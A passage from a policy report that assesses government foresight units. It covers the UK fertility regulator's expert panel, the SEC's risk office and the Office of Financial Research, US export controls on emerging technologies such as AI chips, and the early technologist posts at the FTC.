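The HFEA gets most of its expertise from people with jobs elsewhere. The international experts are mostly researchers and doctors, whose universities and clinics presumably pay their salaries. Meeting them at a conference they would attend anyway keeps the cost down. Outside advisers also sit on the committee. Rugg-Gunn joined when it needed someone who understood chemical changes that switch genes on and off. In late 2025 staff were recruiting three to five statisticians to review the evidence for the extra treatments that clinics sell.

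A few policy staff prepare the papers, and some stay for years. Dina Halai, who wrote the 2020 ranking as scientific policy manager, presented the embryo testing proposals in 2026 as head of scientific policy. Staff turnover in 2025–26 rose above the HFEA's target range of 5 to 15% only once. Lower income than expected contributed to a deficit of £299,000 that year.

Experts may judge their own field too favourably. Rugg-Gunn's institute holds an HFEA research licence, and the committee's chair, Tim Child, declares consultancy work for overseas fertility businesses. Religious leaders raised a broader version of this concern when the panel began. Cardinal Cormac Murphy-O'Connor, then head of the Catholic Church in England and Wales, said the HFEA was "not an adequate body" to judge the ethics of new technologies and proposed a separate national committee.

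The HFEA publishes members' interests, and eight of the 12 board members at the May 2026 meeting were lay people. The committee also rejected a test that some companies and a clinic founder wanted to offer, which is evidence against the suspicion that it serves the fertility business. Bias towards research is harder to rule out, because scientists who work with embryos may underrate other people's moral objections, and a declaration of interests will not reveal that.

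The panel has also helped with urgent questions. In November 2006 two universities applied to put human DNA into animal eggs to make embryos for stem cell research. The House of Commons *Select Committee on Science and Technology Fifth Report* records that the HFEA consulted its panel 23 days later. The report does not record any advance warning from the panel about these applications, but the HFEA already had the panel to ask.

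### Answers to the four questions

The staff spotted embryo models and artificial intelligence. They ranked artificial intelligence high by 2020, and fertility clinics were increasingly using it by 2026. They were slower to treat lab-grown eggs and sperm as a priority, and seem to have missed how patients would obtain genetic scores. False alarms do little harm here, because a mistaken ranking leads to an unnecessary literature review.

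The lead time was longest for mitochondrial donation, where researchers had to apply for a licence, and shortest for genetic scoring. The committee gave its verdict on scoring about 18 months before the press reported that British patients were using it. That was enough time to write guidance for clinics but not to amend an Act.

The clearest evidence of uptake is the board's decision in December 2016 to approve the treatment on its expert panel's terms. The HFEA has also turned its committee's views into guidance. Its advice to government on embryo models and lab-grown eggs and sperm has not yet led to legislation.

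The HFEA has continued its horizon scanning since 2004 under several chairs and governments. Most of the experts work elsewhere, so the HFEA can replace one without losing the system, but it depends on a few employees to remember what those experts said.

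## Finance: the US Securities and Exchange Commission's risk office and the Office of Financial Research

In February 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had one employee in its risk office, which was responsible for looking ahead. The SEC regulates the sale and trading of shares and bonds, and supervises exchanges, brokers and investment managers. After the crisis, Congress created a much larger unit in the Treasury Department, the Office of Financial Research, and gave it funding that did not depend on annual votes. By 2026 the Treasury was cutting that unit by about two thirds, while the SEC's economists had grown into a division of about 170 people.

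### Looking around the corner

In September 2003 New York's attorney general revealed that several mutual fund companies had let Canary Capital, a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients), trade their shares after the market closed. Canary could therefore act on evening news at that afternoon's prices. SEC examiners then requested documents from about 100 firms and found that the practice was widespread. They had put the largest fund groups on a two-year inspection cycle in 2002, but the attorney general uncovered the trading before they did. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)*, the SEC's new chairman, William Donaldson, told examiners to start "looking around the corner and over the hill".

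Donaldson also wanted a group that belonged to none of the SEC's divisions. In July 2004 he chose Charles Fishkin, a risk manager at the investment company Fidelity, to direct a new Office of Risk Assessment and report directly to him. The office had a budget of $2.5 million and a staff of five, according to Accounting Today's *SEC taps Fishkin to head new risk unit* (2004). The SEC (2004) said the office would concentrate on identifying new or resurgent kinds of fraud early. But much of its work was coordination. According to the SEC's *Office of Risk Assessment* (2005), it analysed data on new trends, managed the agency's process for assessing risk, and helped the divisions with their own assessments.

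A columnist at the trade magazine Compliance Week had compared the plan to the police unit in the film *Minority Report* that arrests people before they commit crimes. In 2005 he was unimpressed to learn that staff were reading academic reports and stock research for warning signs, and that Fishkin kept the results in a "big binder" until he could get a computer program to display them. Reading such material is a normal part of horizon scanning. The bigger problem is that the warnings in the binder never reached the public, so nobody can check them against what happened.

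In December 2006 the SEC (2006) announced that Fishkin was leaving for AllianceBernstein, an asset manager. Christopher Cox, who had replaced Donaldson, said Fishkin's programme would have "a lasting effect". The search for a successor took more than a year, during which managers moved the remaining staff to other parts of the agency. Jonathan Sokobin, the deputy chief economist, took over in March 2008, two weeks before the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. He told Compliance Week that he had inherited "an office of one", a single accountant. The SEC (2008) had promised to double the office's professional staff that year.

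### Whether the empty office mattered

On 7 October 2008, Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, testified at a House of Representatives committee hearing on the rescue of the insurer AIG. *Testimony of Lynn E Turner* (Turner, 2008) mentions the risk office in one sentence of a long list of causes, which included reckless lending and lax credit rating agencies. Turner cited the office as a sign that regulation had failed to keep pace, along with the loss of 146 enforcement staff in two years and a 2004 decision to let the largest investment banks hold less capital. Answering questions, he was blunter, describing the office as down to its last employee, who "could turn the lights out" when he went home at night.

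Cox told Congress two weeks later that the office had seven people when he arrived in 2005 and had seven now. Compliance Week found that both men were right, because Sokobin had rebuilt the office in the intervening months. Sokobin replied that the SEC had never intended the office to be responsible for risk at investment banks. That job belonged to the Division of Trading and Markets, which in early 2008 had 30 people working on risk management, 22 of them on brokers and dealers.

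Sokobin was right about who had the formal duty. But when Fishkin left, the SEC credited the office with examining the risks of new products and increasingly complex financial instruments, a description that fits the mortgage securities that brought down the banks. An office with that job could have warned about those securities without supervising any bank.

The timing weakens Turner's argument. Lenders made many of the worst mortgage loans in 2005 and 2006, when Fishkin's office was at or near full strength, and there is no public record that it warned about them. The SEC also already had people who could see trouble. In September 2008 its inspector general reported that Trading and Markets had noticed several danger signs at Bear Stearns, including a heavy concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made the bank reduce those risks. Seven more analysts with no power over the bank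 would probably not have changed that.

Sokobin named two successes, though the evidence for both is his own account. He said enforcement staff gave the office some of the credit for their work on options backdating, in which companies pretended to have granted executives share options on an earlier day when the share price was lower. He said the office had also helped work out how exposed money market funds were to subprime mortgages. Savers treat these funds almost like cash, and in September 2008 one large fund lost enough to start a run, but its losses came from lending to Lehman Brothers, not from mortgages.

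### How an outlier screen works

In 2009 the SEC merged the risk office and its economists into a new division, now called the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis. The agency had just been embarrassed by its failure to catch Bernard Madoff, who confessed to an enormous investment fraud in December 2008. An outside analyst, Harry Markopolos, had been warning SEC staff about the fraud since 2000. Madoff had reported small gains almost every month, whatever the market did, a pattern that a computer can search for.

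An outlier screen flags members of a group that look very different from the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 hedge funds follow similar strategies. Over three years a typical fund loses money in 12 of the 36 months, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much funds differ from one another, is three months. A fund that reports only one losing month is almost four standard deviations from the typical fund. If the results follow a bell curve, about one honest fund in 8,000 would have so few losing months by luck. An examiner who finds such a fund among 500 has good reason to ask for its bank records.

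Few frauds are that obvious, so staff might set the cut-off at two standard deviations, or six losing months. Chance alone would then put about 11 honest funds on the list. If five of the 500 funds are frauds and four of those fall below the cut-off, the list has about 15 names, and roughly one in four is a fraud. The list would be a poor basis for an accusation, but it is a good way to choose which funds to visit when staff don't have time to visit them all.

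The SEC called its hedge fund screen the Aberrational Performance Inquiry. Lewis (2012), the agency's chief economist, said in the speech *Risk Modeling at the SEC* that his staff had built the model with the examiners who would use it. ThinkAdvisor reported that the work had led to eight enforcement actions by September 2014. These cases show that the screen can work, but they don't show how often it does, because the SEC did not say how many funds its staff had flagged or what examiners found at the other flagged funds.

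Screens that compare a firm with its peers can miss a careful fraudster who invents ordinary-looking returns. More seriously for a foresight unit, they cannot reveal a danger that the whole group shares. In 2006, for example, a bank with large holdings of mortgage securities looked much like its competitors.

### Screening company accounts

Lewis's staff were also building an Accounting Quality Model to find companies whose accounts looked odd for their industry. A company's profit rarely matches the cash it takes in, because it records a sale when it makes one and may collect the money later. Accountants call the difference accruals. If a company reports a profit of $10 million but takes in $4 million of cash, its accruals are $6 million. If a comparison with similar companies predicts accruals of $4.5 million, the other $1.5 million may reflect its managers' judgement, such as an optimistic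 guess about how many customers will pay.

Academic models had usually used that unexplained remainder to measure managers' discretion. Lewis added evidence about how the remainder arose. Some of it consisted of direct signs of manipulation, such as frequent changes of auditor, late accounts, or high profits reported to shareholders alongside low ones reported to the tax authorities. Other evidence suggested a motive, such as a loss of market share that managers might want to hide.

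Lewis said the SEC was far from having a model that could detect fraud. Accounting rules leave room for judgement, so an odd set of accounts may be legal, and many academics thought the standard models often failed. A false alarm wastes investigators' time and can harm an innocent company. Lewis's staff used the usual test for such models, which is how well they predict the SEC's past enforcement cases. But a model that does well on this test may only be good at finding the frauds that the SEC already knew how to catch. It can help examiners decide where to look, but Donaldson had wanted to find new kinds of fraud.

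### Why the SEC's economists lasted

The economists became hard to do without because of their work on rules, which had little to do with early warning. In 2011 a federal appeals court threw out an SEC rule because the agency had not properly assessed its economic effects. After that, commissioners needed economists to help write rules that would survive in court. According to *How DERA Helps with Rulemaking (and More)* (Dunshee, 2026), the division has about 170 people, most with doctorates in economics, finance or a related field. They analyse proposed rules and help investigators calculate, for example, the odds that a suspicious run of profitable trades was luck.

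In 2014 the SEC revived the risk office's name for a new office inside its Division of Economic and Risk Analysis, where it is now a small part of the staff. *About the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis*, updated in November 2026, lists 11 people in the risk office and 34 in the office that supports lawsuits. The risk office publishes a quarterly outlook on markets and risks, helps plan examinations, and supports the SEC's work with international regulators. Another ten people in the division build artificial intelligence tools in an Office of Analytics and Super Intelligence Solutions.

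The SEC's inspector general audited the division in April 2019 (Report 553). The people who used its analysis valued it highly, but the auditors wanted the division to formally measure the effect of its work where it could. The hedge fund cases have the same gap. Colleagues' satisfaction is good evidence that an analyst is helpful, but weaker evidence that the analysis led examiners to choose better targets.

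The division is now part of a smaller agency. The SEC had more than 5,000 employees in 2024 and requested 4,177 for fiscal 2027, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC*.

### The Office of Financial Research

During the 2008 crisis, officials discovered they did not know who owed what to whom, particularly outside the banks. In response, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the heads of the financial regulators meet under the Treasury secretary, and an Office of Financial Research (OFR) to supply the council with data and analysis. OFR can, on the council's behalf, require financial institutions to hand over data, but it cannot make a bank change its behaviour.

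Its early recruits came from Wall Street as well as universities. The first director, Richard Berner, had been chief US economist at the bank Morgan Stanley (Kutler 2026, *U.S. Treasury’s Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts*). One of the first working papers was by Richard Bookstaber, whose book *A Demon of Our Own Design* had warned before 2008 of a financial breakdown.

### Lending that nobody could see

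OFR's most solid achievement concerns repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a borrower sells a bond and promises to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more, which amounts to a loan secured by the bond. Several large firms failed in 2008 when lenders stopped renewing such loans.

Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* dates OFR's first repo data to 2019, when it began collecting figures on loans that pass through a central clearing house. These figures left out the largest part of the market, in which the two sides deal directly with each other. OFR issued a rule to collect data on these direct loans in May 2024, and the first daily reports arrived that December, 16 years after the financial crisis. OFR's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* estimated the direct loans at about $5 trillion, on top of roughly $7 trillion that regulators could already see. The data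 showed that the market was larger and used more kinds of collateral than previously thought.

Hedge funds do much of the borrowing, partly for the basis trade. Suppose a fund buys a Treasury bond for $100 and at the same time agrees to sell it in three months for $101.10. It borrows $98 in the repo market, paying $1 in interest over the three months. The fund has locked in a profit of ten cents, a 5% return on the $2 of its own money. But the lender can change the terms whenever the loan comes up for renewal. If it asks the fund to put up $4 instead of $2, the fund must raise the other $2 at once or sell bonds. If many funds sold together, prices would fall, and lenders would ask funds to put up still more money.

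In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors rushed to turn assets into cash and the Treasury market nearly stopped working. Feldberg, who used to work at OFR, argues against cutting the office in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*. He writes that its researchers had warned about the basis trade long before, but that their later research found the trade was not the biggest cause of the trouble. The warning was therefore right that the market was fragile but only partly right about why. The office deserves credit for publishing evidence that weakened its own best-known warning, which few forecasters do.

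The borrowing has grown since. In March 2026 the Office of Financial Research's *Calm Markets and Underlying Risks* (2026) reported that hedge funds' repo borrowing had risen by 154% since 2022, and that their positions in Treasury bonds and related contracts had grown by $1 trillion in a year to about $4.1 trillion. FindKnowDo's *OFR Researchers Warn of Potential Financial Contagion from the Repo Markets* summarises work that found hedge funds were the largest net borrowers in the repo market. The warning is specific and dated, so later researchers will be able to check it against what happens.

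### Warnings too broad to score

Most of OFR's annual report is harder to judge. The 2025 edition covers cyberattacks, businesses, households, banks, insurers, hedge funds, private lenders, shares, bonds and money markets, a list so long that a future crisis will almost certainly start somewhere on it. OFR does identify some risks as smaller, judging, for example, that bad commercial property loans are less of a worry than a year earlier and that the Treasury market worked well under stress. But it declines to predict when trouble will come, because people tend to reduce a risk once it is obvious, and it adds that "nothing in this report necessarily implies a need for regulation".

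The office's tools gave less help with the bank failures of March 2023. Its Bank Systemic Risk Monitor tracks the risks that the largest banks pose to the financial system. Silicon Valley Bank was only about the sixteenth largest in the country, but regulators guaranteed all its deposits to stop panic from spreading after it sold bonds at a loss and depositors fled. OFR's staff may have raised the underlying problem with the council in private, but a monitor designed around size was poorly suited to identifying which bank would fail.

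Private credit, in which investment managers lend directly to companies, may be the next data gap. Feldberg put the market at $2 trillion in mid-2025, growing by 20% a year, and noted that OFR, the council and the Federal Reserve had all said they lacked the data to understand it. Spotting a data gap is useful foresight only if someone then fills it, and after 2008 OFR took 14 years to do that, with a staff that at times exceeded 200.

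### Two rounds of cuts

Berner left at the end of 2017, during the first Trump administration. Competition Policy International's *Trump administration shrinks finance watchdog* reported that 40 employees learned in August 2018 that they would lose their jobs, after officials decided to cut the budget by a quarter, to about $76 million. The Biden administration gradually rebuilt the office, and the second Trump administration then cut it much further.

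| Date | Staff |
|---|---|
| Before the cuts of fiscal 2018 | 210 |
| After them, before the August layoffs took effect | 152 |
| Fiscal 2021 | 111 |
| January 2025 | 205 |
| September 2025 | 109 |
| Planned for fiscal 2026 | 72 |

(The figures for 2021 and 2026 are full-time equivalents, and the others count employees.)

Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reported that most of the staff who left OFR in 2025 did so by accepting offers of paid leave followed by resignation. In March 2026 the Treasury gave notice of layoffs that would take effect by mid-May and leave the office with about 70 people. Current and former employees said the administration had also limited what the office could publish, and that the data team was down to a few people. In 2025 OFR closed the Joint Analysis Data Environment, two years after its launch.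 This shared computer system had let different regulators study the same data.

Republican critics say that OFR duplicates work done elsewhere. They have a point about its surveys of risk, since the Federal Reserve publishes two such reports a year and the International Monetary Fund and others publish their own. But nobody else was collecting the repo data. Even so, the provisional figures in OFR's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* show a larger proportional cut to the data staff, from 29 to 10 (about two thirds), than to the researchers, from 40 to 24 (40%). Technology and support staff would fall by slightly more than two thirds.

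### Why its own income did not protect it

Congress funded OFR through a levy on large bank holding companies and certain other big financial firms. Most agencies rely on money that Congress approves each year, which a hostile committee can cut, but Congress would have to change the law to cut off OFR's funding. In 2017 the House passed a bill to abolish the office. Senator Ted Cruz introduced others in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and a House version of the 2025 budget act would have sharply limited the office's funds. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the 2025 provision did not belong in that kind of bill.

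So the levy worked as designed, but the cuts came from the Treasury instead. OFR's director reports to the Treasury secretary, and in 2026 managers told staff that the layoffs resulted from the Treasury's decision to shrink the budget. The office was also in a weak position to object because it had not had a Senate-confirmed director since 2022.

A shortage of money did not cause the cuts at OFR. The office expected to have $153 million available in fiscal 2026, including a balance it must carry over to cover the start of each year, and to spend $86 million. About $23.5 million of that spending was the one-off cost of losing staff, such as severance pay. Banks pay the levy that funds OFR, so the cuts do not reduce the federal deficit, but they lower the banks' payments from $94 million in fiscal 2025 to an estimated $52 million in 2027.

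Dodd-Frank requires OFR to have a data centre and a research centre, and the Treasury is keeping both. Like the law that established the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research office, Dodd-Frank requires the office to exist but sets no minimum size. congress.wiki's *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in January by Representative Bill Foster, that would set minimum budgets and staff numbers and give OFR's director sole control of both. The bill would fix the weakness the cuts exposed, although a president could still appoint a director who wanted a smaller office.

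### Answers to the four questions

The SEC's risk office has no published record of warnings from its first five years, and the SEC as a whole missed Madoff's fraud and failed to act on Bear Stearns. The office's later screens found real wrongdoers among hedge funds. OFR's staff usefully found that hedge funds were borrowing heavily against Treasury bonds and that regulators could not see much of the lending.

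The OFR warned about the basis trade during the 2010s, so regulators had time to act before March 2020. The SEC's screens look for frauds already under way, so lead time hardly applies to them. They can shorten a fraud, which may help its victims as much as a forecast would.

The clearest examples of the two offices' work being used are the eight hedge fund cases at the SEC and, for OFR, the data that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses in calculating the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which replaced the discredited LIBOR as a benchmark for loans. OFR also counts how often regulators write financial data standards into their rules. The count fell from seven in fiscal 2024 to zero in 2025, which the office attributes to the administration's policy of deregulation. OFR still reported exceeding its performance targets in 2025, even though it lost almost half its staff, because the targets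 measured how promptly it updated its monitors and answered the council's questions.

Both offices hired well at the start, including from Fidelity and Morgan Stanley. One director's departure was enough to empty the SEC's risk office, because it was small and no division needed its work day to day. The economists who absorbed it have lasted through changes of chairman and party, partly because the SEC cannot safely write a rule without them. OFR had a legal mandate and a levy, and more than 50 former officials and academics, including two former Federal Reserve chairs, wrote to Congress in its support in June 2025. But the Treasury secretary did not want to keep it at full size.

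## Export controls: the US search for emerging technologies

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which civilian goods American companies need a licence to export because foreign militaries could also use them. In fiscal 2023 its staff processed nearly 38,000 applications and approved 85% of them. The Bureau must name a technology before it can control it, because exporters can only follow a rule that describes their product. In 2018 Congress ordered the government to keep identifying new technologies, which gave the Bureau an explicit legal duty to look ahead. The October 2022 controls on advanced chips are the best test of its foresight because they covered a technology that the Bureau had named four years earlier.

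### Who does the looking

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has to be exact enough for a company to check its product against. One 2020 entry covers the know-how for polishing 300 mm silicon wafers so that any patch of 26 by 8 mm is flat to within 20 nanometres. "Microprocessor technology" would be too broad to be a useful entry, because it would cover much of the electronics industry. Published information needs no licence, so the Bureau of Industry and Security also has to act before researchers publish the main results.

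The Office of Technology Evaluation, part of the Bureau of Industry and Security, runs the search. According to the bureau's *Office of Technology Evaluation (OTE)*, its staff use trade data and intelligence to identify new technologies and to study foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get an equivalent product elsewhere. In an invented example, an American company sells $100 million of machines a year, including $30 million to China, and spends a fifth of its revenue on research. If the United States bans the Chinese sales and the company still spends a fifth of its revenue on research, that spending falls by $6 million, while China can buy equivalent machines from a Japanese rival.

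An outside committee advises the office on what may emerge over five to ten years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC)* lists ten members. Six are academics, and the others work for the chip designer Qualcomm, the chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials, and the defence contractors General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin. The bureau's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026) budgets $27,498 a year for the committee, including 0.3 of a staff post. Members are unpaid and cover their own travel.

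Executives at equipment companies know better than most civil servants which machines Chinese factories cannot make themselves, but their companies lose sales if the Bureau acts on that knowledge. The committee's charter treats outside members as representatives, not as special government employees, so the main conflict-of-interest laws for federal staff do not cover them. Congress also exempted the committee from the usual rules on open meetings and public records. This protects secrets but prevents outsiders from seeing whether members argue for their employers' interests. The UK's fertility regulator, by contrast, publishes its advisers' interests and the minutes of their meetings.

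### What Congress ordered

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (in Title 50 of the U.S. Code) requires an ongoing interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already controlled. Officials must consider progress abroad, the harm that controls could do to the technologies' development in the United States, and whether the controls would work. They must also invite public comment.

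The State Department must then propose each technology to the relevant group of allied and other exporting countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers arms and goods with military uses, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons. If the group has not agreed to control the technology within three years, American officials decide whether the United States should continue its own control.

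The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, also relies on the Bureau's lists to decide which deals foreign investors must report.

### The 2018 notice

In November 2018 the Bureau published a notice with 14 broad categories, such as biotechnology, robotics and artificial intelligence, and 45 examples. It asked the public how to choose among them and received 246 responses. Several examples later became the subject of controls:

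| Example in the 2018 notice | Later control | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic and genetic engineering | Software for assembling genetic material, October 2021 | 3 years |
| AI chipsets | Advanced AI chips for China, October 2022 | 4 years |
| Quantum computing | Quantum computers and components, September 2024 | 6 years |
| Stacked memory on chip | High-bandwidth memory for AI chips, December 2024 | 6 years |
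| AI cloud technologies | Chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, November 2026 | 8 years |

These hits were easy because the notice was so broad. It named 11 branches of artificial intelligence and most of the fields that a university engineering faculty studies, without ranking them or predicting when any would matter. It left out chipmaking equipment, which turned out to be as important as the chips, but this is only partly a miss because section 1758 excludes technologies that were already controlled, as some of that equipment was.

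Only the first control in the table came through section 1758. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* lists 47 controls in all, 46 agreed with other countries and one that the United States adopted alone. The total makes the search look more productive than it was, because 24 of the 46 are chemicals that the Bureau added on a single day in June 2020. Those chemicals came from the Australia Group's regular talks and had no obvious link to the 2018 notice. The most recent control, from December 2024, covers machines that make peptides automatically.

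The one unilateral control covered software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data. The Bureau imposed it in January 2020 and renewed it twice while American diplomats sought an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. They did not reach one, and the control lapsed in January 2023.

### Why the Bureau went slowly

The bluntest criticism came from the staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Their paper, *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof 2021), concluded that the Commerce Department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". Two and a half years after the notice, the Bureau had not finished a list of emerging technologies. For foundational technologies, it had only asked the public, in August 2020, how to define the term. The advisory committee first met under its new mandate in May 2020, and its three meetings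 by June 2021 had produced no visible result. According to Reuters, the Commerce Department declined to answer the criticism directly.

Rafaelof argued that the delay left foreign investment poorly screened. American AI start-ups had taken in just over $17 billion from abroad in 2019 and 2020, and a finished list would probably have required some of those investors to report their deals. But the report did not identify any harmful deal that went through because there was no list. Its example of a risky deal was a Chinese joint venture with a maker of robotic suits, which the investment committee had stopped.

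The Bureau moved slowly partly because the Act did not define "emerging" or "foundational". It tried for years to sort technologies into the two groups, even though the law treated them alike and the Bureau could have dropped the distinction in 2018. It did so in May 2022, when its officials said the sorting had sometimes delayed controls, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

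Agreement with other countries also took time, but it mattered because a control that only one country applies mostly moves sales to another. Torres Trade Law's *BIS's New Approach to Identifying "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2022) describes a proposal to control four marine toxins unilaterally. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the controls through the Australia Group eight months later, so waiting for partners need not take years. The remaining reason for delay was harm to American companies. In 2020 the Bureau described its technology reviews as a way to design controls that kept the affected industries competitive, and section 1758 requires much the same. A unit whose job includes protecting an industry will tend to wait for stronger evidence before restricting it.

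According to Cotoia, a compliance consultant, the Commission recommended in November 2021 that the task move to a new group under the defence secretary. The Bureau is still responsible for it five years later.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, the computers built around them, and the equipment for making advanced chips. It used its general powers rather than section 1758, and the rules took effect before the public could comment.

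The push for the controls seems to have come from the White House. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced that the United States would stop trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in such technologies and would seek "as large of a lead as possible". Two members of his staff, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, had come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University where Khan had written about the chip supply chain. There is no public evidence that the evaluation office or its committee proposed the controls, but the committee can meet in private, so it could have done so without a public record.

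Rafaelof notes that some respondents to the Bureau's 2018 notice had recommended controls on certain uses of high-end AI chips. A national commission on artificial intelligence repeated the recommendation in March 2021. The foresight process had therefore collected a good suggestion nearly four years early, but it was adopted only after officials outside the Bureau decided that slowing China's progress was worth the cost to American companies. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had warned investors in August 2022 that new licence requirements could cost it $400 million of sales in one quarter.

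The White House also reversed the order of the other steps by imposing the controls first and then persuading Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, to adopt similar ones in 2023. Officials defined the chips by measurable thresholds, which avoided the argument over what counts as "emerging" but let companies design chips to fall just under them. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a version with connections to other chips just slow enough to be legal. The Bureau closed that gap in October 2023, a year after the controls began.

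### Chip policy since 2025

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped how many most countries could buy. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that more than a year later the rule was not being enforced but had not been formally rescinded. The administration had by then withdrawn one attempt at a replacement.

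Meanwhile, chips became part of trade negotiations. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China a chip designed to meet the earlier limits, then allowed the sales again that summer. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much more powerful chip in return for a share of the revenue. Technical staff have difficulty giving useful warnings about a chip when the decision depends on what China offers in exchange.

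In autumn 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, championed a rule extending restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they partly owned. China soon restricted exports of rare earth magnets, citing the rule among its reasons, and the two governments then agreed to suspend the rule. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026 reprinted by Transport Topics, reported that career staff had warned Kessler the rule would be hard to implement. A person familiar with the Bureau's operations denied this. Any such warning seems to have concerned paperwork, not Chinese retaliation.

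In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Chinese companies could previously rent the computing power of chips they could not legally buy. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries where officials see a high risk of smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally ends the Diffusion Rule.

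Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned for 11 days and faced questions in Congress, including on export controls, according to Betz (2026), in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*. Former officials also told CBS News that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, 2026). If they are right, the department already had warnings, and the scandal gave it the motive to act, as Three Mile Island did for the nuclear researchers.

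### Losing technical staff

GAO found that the Bureau's funded posts grew from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, and recommended long-term workforce planning. Bloomberg later counted 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a fall of 19%. At least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences had left. In the division that writes and administers the controls, ten of the 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. A person familiar with the Bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and unwilling to change how they worked.

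The office that worked with allies on export controls was empty, and 46 of the 47 section 1758 controls depended on such cooperation. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked whether the Bureau was still sending representatives to the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group.

More money is coming, mostly for enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security requested $303 million for fiscal 2026, including $6 million, or about 2%, for specialised engineers and technical experts, according to Axios (2025). Contact with industry, the usual source of early signals, has narrowed. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted Kessler saying that communication with outsiders should be "very cabined-in", and in November 2026 the Bureau's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page listed no upcoming meetings. By law, the emerging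 technology committee should meet at least every 120 days.

### Answers to the four questions

The Bureau's staff named AI chips, stacked memory and quantum computing early, but their list was so broad that it would have been hard to leave them out. They did not foresee how quickly companies would design around a threshold. The list also included "smart dust", a term for tiny wireless sensors, which has not led to a control. This cannot count as a false alarm because the notice contained no prediction that smart dust would matter by a particular date.

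The lead time on AI chips was almost four years, enough to write a careful rule and consult other countries. The Bureau spent much of that time on definitions. Of the five examples in the table, only genetic engineering led to a control through the process Congress created.

The experts came from companies and universities and cost the government almost nothing. In its fiscal 2021 budget request, the Bureau asked Congress for five more posts to help with the work. The statute has protected the process from abolition but did not prevent the loss of staff.

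Publishing a reactor's weakness helps everyone who owns one, but publishing a list of promising technologies before controlling their export shows rivals what to buy, copy or fund in the meantime. Chinese buyers who read the 2018 notice had nearly four years to stock up on AI chips. The notice's broad categories probably revealed little, since Rafaelof's comparison shows that many matched the industrial priorities China had announced in 2015. Exact thresholds reveal more, because chip designers can learn from them how powerful a legal product can be.

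The committee's 2026 charter requires members to hold or obtain top-secret clearance. Secrecy keeps the committee's advice from rivals, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the warnings that proved wrong, as at the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Publishing the advice after a delay of, say, five years would let outsiders check its accuracy once it had lost most of its value to rivals.

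## Consumer protection: how the US Federal Trade Commission hired technologists

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects American consumers from dishonest businesses and enforces the laws against monopoly. Since 1938 the law has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" of any kind, so the FTC, unlike export officials, doesn't have to name a technology before it can act. If a phone app secretly copies its users' contacts, the agency can sue without waiting for a rule about apps. But someone has to discover what the app is doing, and a lawyer can't learn that from the company's privacy policy. Since 2011 the FTC has tried four ways of employing people who could find out.

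### Four attempts since 2011

In November 2010 the FTC named Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who already advised it part-time, as its first chief technologist, starting in January 2011. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, he joined on a one-year leave of absence. Most of his successors were also academics, and none of the first five stayed as long as two years.

A chief technologist could explain technology to commissioners but had few people to run tests. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Starts Up New Tech Research Office*, the agency set up a Mobile Technology Unit in 2012 to study smartphones. By 2015 the unit had about 15 lawyers and technologists, according to Nextgov's *FTC Launches Investigative Arm to Tackle Internet of Things, Big Data* (2015). That March the agency turned it into an Office of Technology Research and Investigation, with plans for two more staff, some interns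 and a two-year fellowship. The office's remit grew much faster than its staff, expanding from phones to include connected cars, smart homes, payment methods and algorithms.

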